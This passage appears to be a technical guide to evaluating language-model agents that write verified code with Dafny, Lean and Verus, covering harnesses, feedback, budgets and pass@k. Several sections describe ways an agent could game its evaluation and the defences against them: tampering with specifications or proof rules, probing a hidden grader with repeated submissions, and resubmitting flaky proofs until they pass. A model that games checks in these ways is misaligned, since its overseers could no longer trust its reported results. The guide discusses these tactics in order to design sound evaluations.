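# Evaluating language-model agents that use a verifier to revise code and specifications

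## How verifiers work and how an agent uses one

A program verifier checks a program against a formal statement of what the program must do. Whereas a test runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results, a verifier analyses the code and tries to prove that it behaves correctly on every input the statement covers. If the proof succeeds, the verifier accepts the program; otherwise, it reports what it could not prove. Work in this field often uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier; Verus, a verifier for Rust; and Lean, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs, including proofs about programs. Such tools had few users among programmers for most of their history, because proving a program correct took much more work than writing it.

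Language models have changed how much work verification takes. A model can write a program together with its proof, run the verifier, read the report and revise, as many times as the budget allows. Researchers call a model an agent when it chooses its own next step and acts through tools in this way. An agent's score depends on both the model and its setup: which tools it may call, how much of the verifier's report it sees, how many tries it gets and when it must stop.

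### What a verifier checks

A verified program has three parts. The specification states which inputs the program must accept (the precondition) and which outputs are correct (the postcondition). The implementation is the code that runs. Proof annotations are statements that the verifier requires to prove that the implementation meets the specification, and they don't change what the program does. They include loop invariants (facts that stay true on every iteration of a loop), assertions, termination measures (which show that a loop must end), and lemmas (small theorems proved separately).

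Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, illustrate these parts with a search through an array. With the names changed and one line left out, their Dafny method looks like this:

```
method FindFirst(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= a.Length
  ensures pos < a.Length ==> a[pos] == key
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> a[j] != key
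{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= pos <= a.Length
  {
    if a[pos] == key { return; }
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The three `ensures` lines are the postconditions. The bounds clause requires the answer to lie between zero and the length of the array. The match clause requires that, if the answer is a position in the array, the value there is the one sought (`==>` means "implies"). The no-earlier-match clause requires that no element before that position equals the value. Together they allow exactly one answer for each input: the position of the first match, or the length of the array if there is none. There is no precondition, so the method must work for every array, including an empty one.

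All three clauses are needed. Without the no-earlier-match clause, a method that only set `pos` to `a.Length` would pass, since the match clause applies only to positions inside the array. Dafny's introductory guide warns that the proof shows that the code matches the programmer's annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

The verifier derives proof obligations from these parts, which are separate logical claims that must all hold before it accepts the program. Ma and colleagues sort them into five kinds. Postconditions must hold when the method exits, and preconditions must hold wherever one piece of code calls another. Safety obligations rule out errors such as reading past the end of an array. Each loop invariant must hold when the loop begins and after every pass. Termination requires some quantity that shrinks with each pass. In `FindFirst`, that quantity is the number of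 elements still to search, which Dafny infers automatically.

Dafny passes the obligations to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and the like can be true. The solver proves an obligation, fails to prove it or runs out of time.

### The missing invariant

`FindFirst` is correct as it stands: it returns the right answer for every array. Dafny nevertheless rejects it.

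A loop may run any number of times, so the verifier cannot check it pass by pass. Instead, it proves that the invariant holds at the start and that one arbitrary pass preserves it, then assumes the invariant holds after the loop ends. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland state that if *I* is the invariant and *B* is the loop condition, then *I* and not-*B* hold on exit. After the loop, the proof can no longer use any other earlier facts about the variables that the loop changes.

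In `FindFirst`, *I* is `0 <= pos <= a.Length` and not-*B* is `pos >= a.Length`, which together give `pos == a.Length`. The bounds clause follows, and the match clause holds vacuously. But the no-earlier-match clause concerns the contents of the array, which the invariant doesn't cover. The early `return` inside the loop has the same gap, because the verifier can use the fact that `a[pos]` equals the key but has no fact about the elements before `pos`. The verifier therefore cannot prove the no-earlier-match clause at either exit from the method, and its report points to that clause.

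The repair is one more line under the existing invariant:

```
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> a[j] != key
```

This creates two new obligations, both easy. When the loop starts, `pos` is zero and there are no earlier elements, so the invariant is trivially true. On each pass, the code moves on only if `a[pos]` differs from the key, so the invariant still holds after `pos` grows by one. At either exit, the invariant is now identical to the missing postcondition, and Dafny accepts the program without any change to the executable code.

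An obligation can therefore fail either because the code is wrong or because the verifier lacks a fact it needs for the proof. If the loop had started at `pos := 1` and skipped the first element, the no-earlier-match clause would also have failed, but this time because the code was wrong. The bounds invariant would have failed too, since it is false at the start for an empty array. The verifier's report identifies only the claim that lacks a proof, so the person or model reading it has to work out whether to fix the code or supply a fact.

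### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny and Verus are solver-based verifiers. The programmer states facts, and the solver finds the reasoning that links them. Nagini, a Python verifier that Ma and colleagues also use, is solver-based too. Lean is a proof assistant, in which the user builds the proof in steps called tactics. Each tactic transforms the claim still to be proved, until no claims remain. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof.

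The files therefore have different layouts, which *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes. In Dafny or Verus, the conditions appear with the method's name and types, and the body interleaves code and proof, as with the invariants above. In Lean, the code is a definition, and the claim about it is a separate theorem with its own proof. A Lean programmer would typically write the array search as a recursive function and prove the theorem by induction, carrying the fact about earlier elements through the induction instead of stating it in a loop invariant.

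When a Lean step fails, an agent can read the exact claim that remains to be proved. When a Dafny run fails, the agent learns which obligation lacks a proof, but usually not which fact would complete it. A time-out is even less informative, because the obligation may be true but too slow to prove. However, Dafny's solver handles most of the routine steps that a Lean proof must spell out.

Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf models formal specifications in all three languages and asked for code with proof. The success rates in 2025 were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The gaps probably reflect some difference in difficulty between the languages, but the task sets also differed. After quality checks, the collection held 6,368 Lean tasks, of which 4,006 came from a source called FVAPPS that had no Dafny or Verus version. Some FVAPPS tasks require several functions and a proof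 that they work together, while tasks from most of the other sources require one function.

### One attempt, or an episode

Suppose a model's first answer to the array task omits the second invariant. In single-shot generation, where the model answers once and receives no feedback, the verifier rejects the answer and the model scores 0 on the task. An agent can submit the same answer, read that the no-earlier-match clause failed, add the missing invariant and resubmit, which brings the score to 1.

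Both scores are right. The single-shot score measures how often a model's first answer contains everything the verifier needs. The agent's score measures how often the model reaches an accepted program before it has to stop, given a particular verifier and set of rules. Neither measures how often the model writes correct code, since the code in `FindFirst` was correct from the start.

An episode is one attempt by an agent at one task, from its first action until it submits or runs out of budget. A repair round is one cycle within an episode in which the agent sends a candidate to the verifier, reads the report and revises. The harness is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools, the memory of earlier turns, the handling of tool output and the stopping rules.

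In the harness that Ma and colleagues built, for example, an episode lasts up to 20 turns, and the model takes one action per turn. It can run the verifier on its current program and get back the kind and location of every failed obligation. It can execute the program on an input of its choice, or run an audit that checks for changes to the specification and for claims assumed instead of proved. It can also submit its program more than once, and the harness keeps the best submission. In some runs it can ask a second model, trained only to write proof annotations, to finish the proof. The harness computes the score from its own record of the verifier's output, so a model cannot raise its score by claiming that its program verifies.

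The verify action is a visible check that the agent may call while it works, and the final grader is the check that decides the reported score. For a task with a fixed specification, they can be the same program. This is less worrying than it would be with tests, because an agent that can see the tests may write code that handles only those cases, whereas an accepted proof covers every input. The remaining danger is that the agent tampers with the specification or the proof rules, which the audit in Ma and colleagues' harness guards against.

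An all-or-nothing score also doesn't show how close a failed attempt came. Ma and colleagues therefore use the weighted share of a program's obligations that the verifier proves as a training signal. The first version of `FindFirst` would score well over half, because the verifier proves that its array accesses are safe, that its loop terminates and that two postconditions hold. In their reported results, they still count a task as solved only if the whole program verifies.

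### Counting attempts with pass@k

A model's output varies from one run to the next, so a single attempt at each task gives a noisy picture. The usual remedy is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, an evaluator runs *n* attempts at the task, with *n* at least as large as *k*, counts the number *c* that succeed, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

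C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. The denominator counts every group of *k* attempts from the *n* that were run. The numerator counts the groups that contain only failures, and is zero when there are fewer than *k* failures. The fraction is the chance that a random group of *k* attempts contains no success, and subtracting it from one gives the chance of at least one success. The evaluator averages the result over all tasks.

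Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at `FindFirst` and three verify. For *k* = 1, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts verifies is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. For *k* = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five attempts contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. This counting formula is unbiased. Treating 30% as the true success rate and computing 1 − 0.7⁵ gives about 83%, but that method gives estimates that are too low on average because the observed rate is itself uncertain.

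For ordinary code, pass@k can make a system look better than it is, because someone still has to pick the good attempt out of the *k*. A verifier with a trustworthy specification mostly removes this problem, because it can pick out the good attempt.

The pass@k formula assumes that attempts are independent. Repair rounds are not, because each one starts from the previous program and the verifier's report on it. Five repair rounds use as many model answers as five fresh attempts, but only the fresh attempts fit pass@5. The comparison matters because a model that left out an invariant once might well have included it on a second try without a report, so one successful repair episode cannot show whether the report was needed.

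### What the model has to write

Evaluations also differ in how much of the program the model must supply. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses all four common forms. The form in which the model must supply the most takes its tasks from an annual contest where people write and verify programs in 90-minute sessions.

| Task form | What the model receives | What the model writes | Where it appears |
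|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring annotations | Specification and working code | Proof annotations | Ma and colleagues ("annotation repair"); 90 tasks in Deng and colleagues |
| Writing code and proof | A fixed specification | Code and annotations | Ma and colleagues ("code generation"); Bursuc and colleagues ("vericoding"); 195 tasks in Deng and colleagues |
| Writing the specification | Code and its proof | Preconditions and postconditions | 196 tasks in Deng and colleagues |
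| Writing everything | A description in ordinary language | Specification, code and annotations | 154 tasks in Deng and colleagues |

To restore annotations for `FindFirst`, the model starts from the method with both invariants deleted. To write code and proof, it starts from the three `ensures` lines and an empty body. In the two forms where the model writes the specification, the verifier's acceptance is not enough to show that the program does the task, because the specification may be too weak. An evaluator then needs a separate way to judge whether the specification is faithful to the task.

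Ma and colleagues report that two models verified more tasks when they wrote both code and proof than when they only restored annotations, even though the first task requires more writing. On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6% when it wrote both and 95.4% when it only restored annotations. For the 35-billion-parameter model that Ma and colleagues trained, the figures were 93.5% and 76.7%. One likely reason is that a model writing its own code can choose an implementation that is easy to prove, while a model restoring annotations has to prove someone else's. Bursuc and colleagues let models change the code between rounds so that they could make it easier to prove. The trained model also had its proof-writing helper when it wrote code.

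The choice of tasks can widen the gap further. SWE-Proof, a second benchmark in the same study, takes real bug reports from Python projects and states the required behaviour as Nagini specifications, with a median length of 117 lines compared with 16 in DafnyBench. Before training, the same model verified 56.3% of the held-out tasks when it wrote code and proof, and 3.1% when it restored annotations. The code-writing form drew on all 500 tasks, while annotation repair could use only the 257 whose reference proof contains annotations. Nagini can verify the other 243 reference solutions without annotations, so only the code-writing form included these easier proofs.

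### From single answers to agents with a shell

Early benchmarks for code-writing models ran tests on a single answer. The best known was HumanEval, a set of small Python tasks from 2021, which brought the pass@k estimator into general use. In 2023, Baldur, a system for writing formal proofs, showed that a model could use the checker's error message as feedback to repair a failed proof.

By 2025 a fixed number of retries was normal. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts on most tasks and passed the error messages from each failure to the next attempt. Deng and colleagues also allowed five, the first from the task description alone and the other four with the full history of attempts and errors. On their hardest form, where the model writes everything, OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 3.62% on the first attempt to 9.37% by the fifth. These percentages are long out of date as a measure of what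 models can do, but they still show that first-attempt scores can be a poor guide to how models compare in a loop. OpenAI's o4-mini began at 0.93%, far behind the 3.34% of Meta's Llama 3.3, but ended at 7.98% against Llama's 7.88%. These figures don't separate the gain from reading the errors from the gain from having four more tries.

In the current form, the model decides when to verify, run the code and submit, and it may have a whole computer to work with. In the most demanding task that Ma and colleagues set, the agent works inside a real software project through a shell, a command line for reading files and running programs. It must submit a verified Nagini program that captures the behaviour a bug report calls for, along with a patch to the project itself. The verifier checks the Nagini program, and the project's own tests, which the agent never sees, check the patch. At its best,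 the trained agent verified the Nagini program in 88.1% of held-out episodes, but its patches passed the hidden tests in at most 72.5%, so verifying a model of the software did not ensure a successful repair.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Agents have also written proofs for software outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

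The specifications came from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program many machine-generated inputs through a chosen entry point to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team restated each test's expected outcome as a property of the compiled program: for any input under 64 megabytes, it exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, checked them. The work covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks. Claude also patched some of the bugs it found.

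The guarantee for the 123 libraries covers only the chosen entry points, in single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor, and it assumes a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. It rules out crashes, but a library could still return a wrong answer. For `FindFirst`, a proof of this kind would show that the method never reads outside the array, but not that it finds the right element. The figure of 239 is not a success rate, because Claude could not prove some targets. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications for those targets, along with the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes, and has invited others to check the work.

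## Setting up the environment, the feedback and the budget

### Tools

An evaluator who wants to set `FindFirst` as an agent task first has to decide what the agent can do. A verifier alone is enough for a repair loop. Ma and colleagues also let the agent run its program and check it for tampering. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests agents on unproved conjectures about integer sequences, supplies a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports how much time and how many tokens remain. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge by them.)

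In Lean, agents also benefit from a way to search Mathlib, the shared library of formalised mathematics, because many proofs reuse its theorems. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such tools by removing them from a Lean harness of the same name. With every tool, the harness solved 69 of 100 university competition problems and 63 of 100 harder algebra problems. It solved 49 of each without the tools for searching the library, testing proof fragments, and inspecting goals and definitions. Adding back any one search tool, or the fragment tester, recovered most of the loss. Search probably matters less for Dafny programs that don't use a large library than for theorems like these.

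A poor starting file can also waste many of an agent's attempts. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a harness in which the model writes a complete Lean proof every round. When Moalla and colleagues reran it, 42.2% of its failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import. That error cannot occur in h1, where the file already imports all of Mathlib. An evaluator who wants to measure proof writing should give the agent a starting file that compiles.

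Whether to allow internet access depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) switched it off so that the agent couldn't look up solutions, while Requena and colleagues allowed web search because they wanted a practical tool. A command line creates a similar risk because the agent can open any file it has access to, so reference solutions and hidden tests belong on a different machine. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), for instance, withholds the reference specification and implementation from the model.

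### What a verifier call returns

A call to the verifier can return a bare verdict, its raw output, or a list of failed obligations with the kind and location of each. For the version of `FindFirst` with the missing invariant, the agent would learn from a bare verdict only that Dafny rejected the program. The raw output would identify the no-earlier-match clause and the exits where the proof failed. A structured list would also classify these as postcondition failures, and the absence of safety or termination failures would suggest that the rest of the loop is sound.

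Ma and colleagues return the structured list together with the verifier's own messages. If a program produces many errors, their harness cuts the list to a sample from each category so the report doesn't fill the model's context window. The harness builds the list from the individual messages and checks its result against the verifier's summary line, to guard against parsing mistakes that would count a failure as a pass.

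Dafny can sometimes also return a counterexample, a set of concrete values for which a claim fails. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) includes counterexamples as an option in its harness. If `FindFirst` wrongly started at `pos := 1`, a counterexample could be an array whose first element is the key, which would show that the code is wrong. Counterexamples are less reliable when an invariant is missing, because the solver may return a state that the real loop never reaches.

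Each call also needs a time limit. Ma and colleagues allow 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 for Nagini, which starts more slowly, and treat a time-out as a failure to verify. Deng and colleagues allow one minute for all seven of their verifiers. Labelling time-outs in the report is useful because an agent should split up a proof that is slow but supply the missing fact when a proof lacks one. The time limit also makes the results depend on hardware, since a faster machine can prove more in 30 seconds.

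### Documentation, examples and prompts

Models are trained on far less Dafny or Verus than Python, so an agent may fail because it gets the syntax wrong. Documentation reduces that risk, and *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) provides it along with worked examples and the evaluator's source code.

Examples chosen for the benchmark can raise the score considerably. Breen and colleagues point to DafnyPro, an earlier system that retrieves hints from a library of hand-picked Dafny proof techniques. It verified 86.2% of DafnyBench with the library and 76.2% without it. Agents that retrieve examples still need the verifier's feedback. The performance of *OProver* (2026), a Lean prover that looks up related proofs before writing its own, dropped more when its developers removed the compiler's feedback than when they removed those proofs.

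Prompts can also have a large effect. Moalla and colleagues compared one-line prompts with detailed ones that described the tools, forbade changing the statement and told the model not to give up just because a problem was open. On six open problems, one attempt with the detailed prompts did better than six attempts with the short ones, with each attempt capped at $150. Published scores should therefore come with the full prompts.

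### Limits on calls, turns, time and money

Attempt counts are hard to compare because one attempt can include many revisions or rounds. Moalla and colleagues note that Goedel-Architect, a Lean system, may revise its proof plan up to 16 times in one attempt, and that an attempt in Requena and colleagues' harness may run for 50 rounds. Both papers report the result as pass@1.

Budgets are easier to compare in dollars. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports costs in dollars because one of its agents combines a cheap model with an expensive one. Token totals are less informative because a new output token can cost up to 100 times as much as a token of cached input (earlier text that the provider has stored for reuse).

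With a spending cap, the evaluator can also compute the score at every smaller cap from a single run, by recording how much each episode had spent when it succeeded. The score at a budget *B* counts the tasks solved for *B* or less. The average cost includes failures, and each episode contributes at most *B*. Suppose that, under a $5 cap, an agent solves one task for $0.50, solves a second for $3 and spends the full $5 on a third without solving it. At *B* = $1, it has solved one task in three at an average cost of $0.83. At *B* = $5, it has solved two in three at an average cost of $2.83.

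This calculation doesn't work if the agent can see its remaining budget, as it can in *OEIS Open*. An agent with $50 to spend may begin with a long exploration that it would skip if it had only $5. That study capped spending at $50 per conjecture on the full set and $200 on a set called LITE, with a limit of 72 working hours. Agents usually reached the spending cap before the time limit.

A tight limit can also hide what a model can do, because the score then partly measures speed. Ma and colleagues report that their mid-sized models wrote correct invariants but used up their 20 turns before completing the proof.

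The opposite problem is an agent that stops too early. Moalla and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and it solved 63 of the 100 algebra problems. With h1's prompt and Lean tools in place of Claude Code's own, it solved 73, but it could still stop without validating its proof or give up after a rejection. In h1 itself, where a rejection always starts another round until the money runs out, it solved 83. We can't attribute the whole gain from 73 to 83 to the stopping rule, because h1 also summarises progress between rounds.

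### The visible check and the final grader

How the remaining rules should work depends on whether the agent can find out that it has succeeded.

When the specification is fixed, an agent can usually determine its score before it submits. The final grader runs the verifier and the integrity audit, and the agent can run both while it works. If the versions and time limits match, a program that passes both checks for the agent will also pass them in the final grading.

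When the agent writes the specification, the feedback it sees covers only part of what the evaluator grades. The verifier can confirm that the specification is well formed, and the harness can try it on some sample cases, but the score depends on whether the specification is faithful to the task. For example, Agarwal and colleagues keep most of their test cases hidden until the agent has submitted.

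Suppose an agent reads a description of the array search and writes a specification with only the bounds clause and the match clause. If the visible cases are all correct answers, the specification accepts them all. A hidden case might pair the array [7, 7] and the key 7 with the answer 1, which is wrong because the first match is at position 0. The specification accepts that answer too, so it fails the hidden case, and the agent had no sign of the problem from the visible check.

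A fixed specification can also omit something that the grader tests. Breen and colleagues wrote Dafny specifications for 250 programming-contest problems, compiled their agent's verified programs to Python, and ran the original contest tests on them. Of 75 verified programs for the easy problems, 32 passed. The other 43 ran out of time or memory, which the specifications didn't restrict. An evaluator who wants efficient programs should tell the agent the time and memory limits and give it a way to measure how much its programs use.

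### Which submission counts

Ma and colleagues keep the best of several submissions, which is harmless when the visible check and the final grader agree. The agent learns nothing about success from submitting that it couldn't learn by running the verifier and the audit, and a careful agent would wait for both to pass before submitting. Ma and colleagues describe their reported rate in terms of the final submission, but an episode ends once a submitted program verifies, so the final and best submissions should give the same pass or fail result.

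With hidden tests, the same rule inflates the score. Suppose an agent drafts three specifications, each with an independent 40% chance of being faithful, and cannot tell which is best. If it must choose one, it succeeds 40% of the time. If the harness grades all three and keeps the best, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The higher score depends on using the hidden tests to choose a draft, but a real user wouldn't have those tests and would still have to choose among the three.

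The inflation occurs even if the agent never sees a result. If the agent does see one, it can also use the grader to guide its revisions. In the array search, the agent could infer from a failure on the two-clause specification that a clause was missing, even though all the visible cases had passed. A percentage would reveal more than a pass or fail, because the agent could change one clause at a time and see how the score changed. When the grader is hidden, the agent should therefore name one submission as final and receive no score until the episode ends.

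Even with a fixed specification, a proof that takes about 30 seconds may pass on one run and time out on the next, so an agent could resubmit it until it passes. Ma and colleagues reduce this risk by storing the verifier's result and reusing it for identical programs. In their annotation task, submitting returns a score that also depends on hidden probes, which are facts from the reference proof that the agent's annotations should be able to establish. The score therefore gives the agent a small hint that the verify action doesn't. The probes don't affect the reported pass rate, but a stricter setup would return only the verdict and the failed obligations.

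### One episode in Ma and colleagues' harness

In a hypothetical episode on `FindFirst`, the agent first uses the verify action on a program that lacks the second invariant, and the harness returns the unproved postcondition with its location. To check whether the code is wrong, the agent uses the second turn to execute the method on an array that contains the key twice. The method returns the first position, which suggests that the code is right and the proof lacks a fact. On the third turn the agent adds the invariant and verifies again, and verification succeeds. It runs the audit on the fourth turn and submits on the fifth. The harness repeats both checks on the submitted program, accepts it and ends the episode with 15 turns unused.

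The model can write out its reasoning before each action, and this text stays in the conversation. If a reply contains no valid action, the harness prompts the model for one and still counts the turn. After a failed submission, the model receives the score and the verifier's report and can continue. The episode ends when a submitted program passes, the model declares it has finished, or the turns run out.

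In runs that include the proof-writing helper, the harness also applies it to every submission, replaces the agent's annotations with the helper's, and keeps whichever version scores higher. The prompt mentions the helper only in these runs, so agents in the comparison runs don't waste turns calling it.

### What extra machinery adds

That helper is one example of a component added to the basic loop. When writing code for DafnyBench, Ma and colleagues' trained model reached 93.5% with the helper and 88.7% without it. On SWE-Proof, it reached 100% with the helper and 87.5% without it. The benefit disappeared at the smallest model size they tested, where the helper was too weak to finish many proofs.

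AxDafny, the harness of Breen and colleagues, has a proposer, a reviewer and a memory. The proposer is a language model that writes a complete Dafny file. The reviewer first checks that the original specification is still there and that the file contains no known ways to bypass the proof. It then runs Dafny, and finally uses another language model to look for cheating that the fixed rules missed. If any stage fails, its findings go back to the proposer. The memory contains the full previous attempt and notes on all earlier ones. A model rewrites these notes after each round. The harness allows 20 rounds.

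AxDafny verified 56.4% of the 250 contest problems, compared with 11.6% for a single answer from GPT-5.5. The comparison doesn't show how much the reviewer or the memory contributed, because AxDafny also had up to 19 more attempts and read the verifier's reports. The success rates by round are more useful for setting a budget. On DafnyBench, where AxDafny reached 92.7% by restoring annotations, most of the gain came in the first five rounds. On the contest problems, where the agent also had to write the code, the success rate kept rising for longer.

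Requena and colleagues, whose design AxDafny adapts, tested its parts separately on 100 Lean competition problems. Repairing a proof from the compiler's errors gave the largest gain, memory the second largest and search tools the smallest. The model proved 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost when its memory consisted of notes it maintained itself rather than a record of its last five attempts. Moalla and colleagues found that the timing of such summaries also matters. On 100 competition problems, h1 solved 50 when it summarised and restarted after every turn, 72 when it did so after ten turns, and 60 when it did so after 200. Frequent restarts lose useful context, while very long conversations seem to make the model less effective.

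Some agent components make results worse. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the components of AutoSpec, an agent for C programs that uses the verifier Frama-C. Each program contains an assertion to prove, and the model writes the loop invariants and function contracts that the proof needs. AutoSpec's program-analysis component splits the program into places that need annotations and asks the model about each in turn. Its feedback component uses the verifier's results. The table gives the percentage of 270 older programs solved at pass@1. The figures for a direct prompt exclude answers that altered the code or the assertion.

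| Model | Direct prompt | Program analysis only | Verifier feedback only | Full AutoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3 | 31.9 | 43.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 6.3 | 32.2 | 36.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 27.4 | 33.5 | 55.1 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7 | 14.2 | 66.0 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 30.3 | 30.1 | 75.5 | 60.7 |

The two models that answered without a separate reasoning stage did best with the full agent. The three that reasoned first did better with verifier feedback alone, and adding program analysis lowered their performance by up to 15 percentage points. Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting up the program makes a model overlook connections between the parts. These models are now old, but the pattern is a good reason to retest every component when the model changes. In the same study, five successive rounds of AutoSpec with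 DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 57.5% of 360 newer programs, while five independent runs solved 25.8%.

Tsoukalas and colleagues' study of formal proof search for mathematical theorems in Lean has the most expensive setup. Their basic agent alternates between writing and checking. If an episode ends without a proof, the agent leaves notes in the file and starts again from there. Their full agent can also call AlphaProof, a system trained to prove Lean theorems, on smaller claims. It keeps a shared collection of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks so that the agent can build on the promising ones.

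The full agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When the researchers later ran the basic agent on those nine, it solved them all. The full agent cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, where it had the clearest advantage, but about twice as much on the others. The basic agent was run only on problems the full agent had solved, so the comparison cannot show whether it would have solved any of the other 344. The basic agent also depended on a strong model, since versions with smaller models solved none of the nine.

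Moalla and colleagues have since narrowed the gap with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five of the problems, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% and $317 for the full agent. Both dollar figures exclude unsuccessful searches; including them raises h1's average to $138. On problem 125, however, all sixteen h1 attempts ended in Lean time-outs, so the full agent still has an advantage there. A simple loop with good tools and a realistic budget is the sensible baseline for an evaluator, and any extra component should have to beat it at the same cost.

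### A sample configuration sheet

The sheet below is for evaluating one model on 200 held-out Dafny tasks with fixed specifications. The dollar and turn limits are examples and should be adjusted after a small pilot on other tasks. If the agent wrote the specifications instead, the visible check would use sample cases, the first submission would end the episode, and the agent would receive no score.

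| Entry | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The agent writes code and annotations | The verifier and audit can serve as both visible check and grader |
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting | The reasoning setting changed which components helped in Xu and colleagues' study |
| Verifier | Dafny 4.11.0 on the same type of machine throughout | Another version or a faster machine may prove different obligations |
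| Tools | Edit, verify, execute, audit, submit | These cover the repair loop without giving access to the grader's files |
| Internet | Off | Solutions to public tasks may be online |
| Starting file | Compiles, with an empty body to fill in | Import and setup errors would hide proof-writing ability |
| Feedback | Kind, place and message for each failed obligation; time-outs labelled | The agent can tell a slow proof from a missing fact |
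| Documentation | Dafny manual and one worked example unrelated to the tasks | The agent can look up syntax without seeing hints for the benchmark |
| Verifier time limit | 60 seconds, for the agent and the grader | A different limit could reverse a result after submission |
| Spending cap | $5 per episode, including any helper models | The whole run costs at most $1,000 |
| Turn limit | 100 | This stops endless loops; a limit of 20 cut off some of Ma and colleagues' models |
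| Budget display | Hidden from the agent | One run then gives the score at every smaller cap |
| Memory | Summarise and restart every ten turns | Ten turns did better than one or 200 in Moalla and colleagues' tests |
| Stopping | Continue until a submission passes or a limit is reached | The model cannot lower its score by giving up early |
| Submission that counts | The first to pass | The agent can run the same checks, so extra submissions reveal nothing new |
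| Final grading | Rerun the verifier and audit on a clean machine | Changes the agent made to its own machine cannot affect the result |
| Records | Every program, report, prompt and cost | Others can recompute the scores and find out why episodes failed |

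## Testing whether feedback helps more than extra attempts

An agent that works through 15 rounds gets 15 chances to have a program accepted. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with a single answer and 60% by the end of a 15-round loop. The verifier's reports may have produced the gain, but the model would also have solved more than 20% with 15 attempts per task and no reports. An evaluator needs to know that success rate to tell how much the reports contributed.

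### Why the average success rate is not enough

The single-answer rate isn't enough to determine whether feedback helps more than extra attempts, because it averages over tasks of different difficulty. If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. As *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains, a benchmark's pass@k is the average of this chance over its tasks, each with its own *p*.

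If every task has a 0.2 chance of being solved on each attempt, pass@15 is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.965. If half the tasks have a 0.4 chance and the other half have none, the average is still 0.2, but pass@15 is only about 0.50 because more attempts never solve the impossible half. Real benchmarks probably fall in between. The middle row of the table shows a set of graded difficulty, with many hard tasks and few easy ones. The share of its tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is 4/(*k* + 4).

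| Task set | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 0.2 chance | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.965 |
| Graded from hard to easy | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Half have a 0.4 chance, half have none | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

A loop that reaches 60% after 15 rounds does better than independent attempts on the last set and worse on the other two. For a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when all tasks are equally hard, so an evaluator who puts the average into the formula will overstate the baseline. The tasks with very low success rates matter most at large *k*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the distribution of these low rates determines how quickly further attempts raise pass@k. Estimating that distribution takes many attempts per task, so the evaluator might as well run the baseline directly.

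Breen and colleagues ran no such baseline for their 20-round loop. GPT-5.5's single-answer rate was 11.6%. At that rate, twenty independent answers per problem could have produced verified solutions to anywhere from 11.6% of the contest problems, if the model always solved the same few, to over 90%, if all the problems were equally hard. The loop's 56.4% falls inside that range. The single-answer rate was also a poor predictor of the loop's results by difficulty. It was 13% on the easy problems and 14% on the medium ones, but the loop reached 75% and 52%.

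The same problem arises when a new agent is compared with a benchmark's published scores. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) gave its agents up to 40 iterations with Lean's feedback, while the benchmark checks one answer per model. The researchers therefore ran the benchmark's own Verus task with Claude Opus 5.5 and a budget of ten iterations, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. A typical proof took about two iterations and cost about a dollar. This lets both sides revise their answers using feedback, but it still doesn't show what ten independent answers would have achieved.

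### Four controls

Independent attempts still require a verifier to identify which one worked. In a loop, the verifier also produces reports that can guide the next attempt. A fair control still uses the verifier to identify successful attempts and changes only the feedback given to the model.

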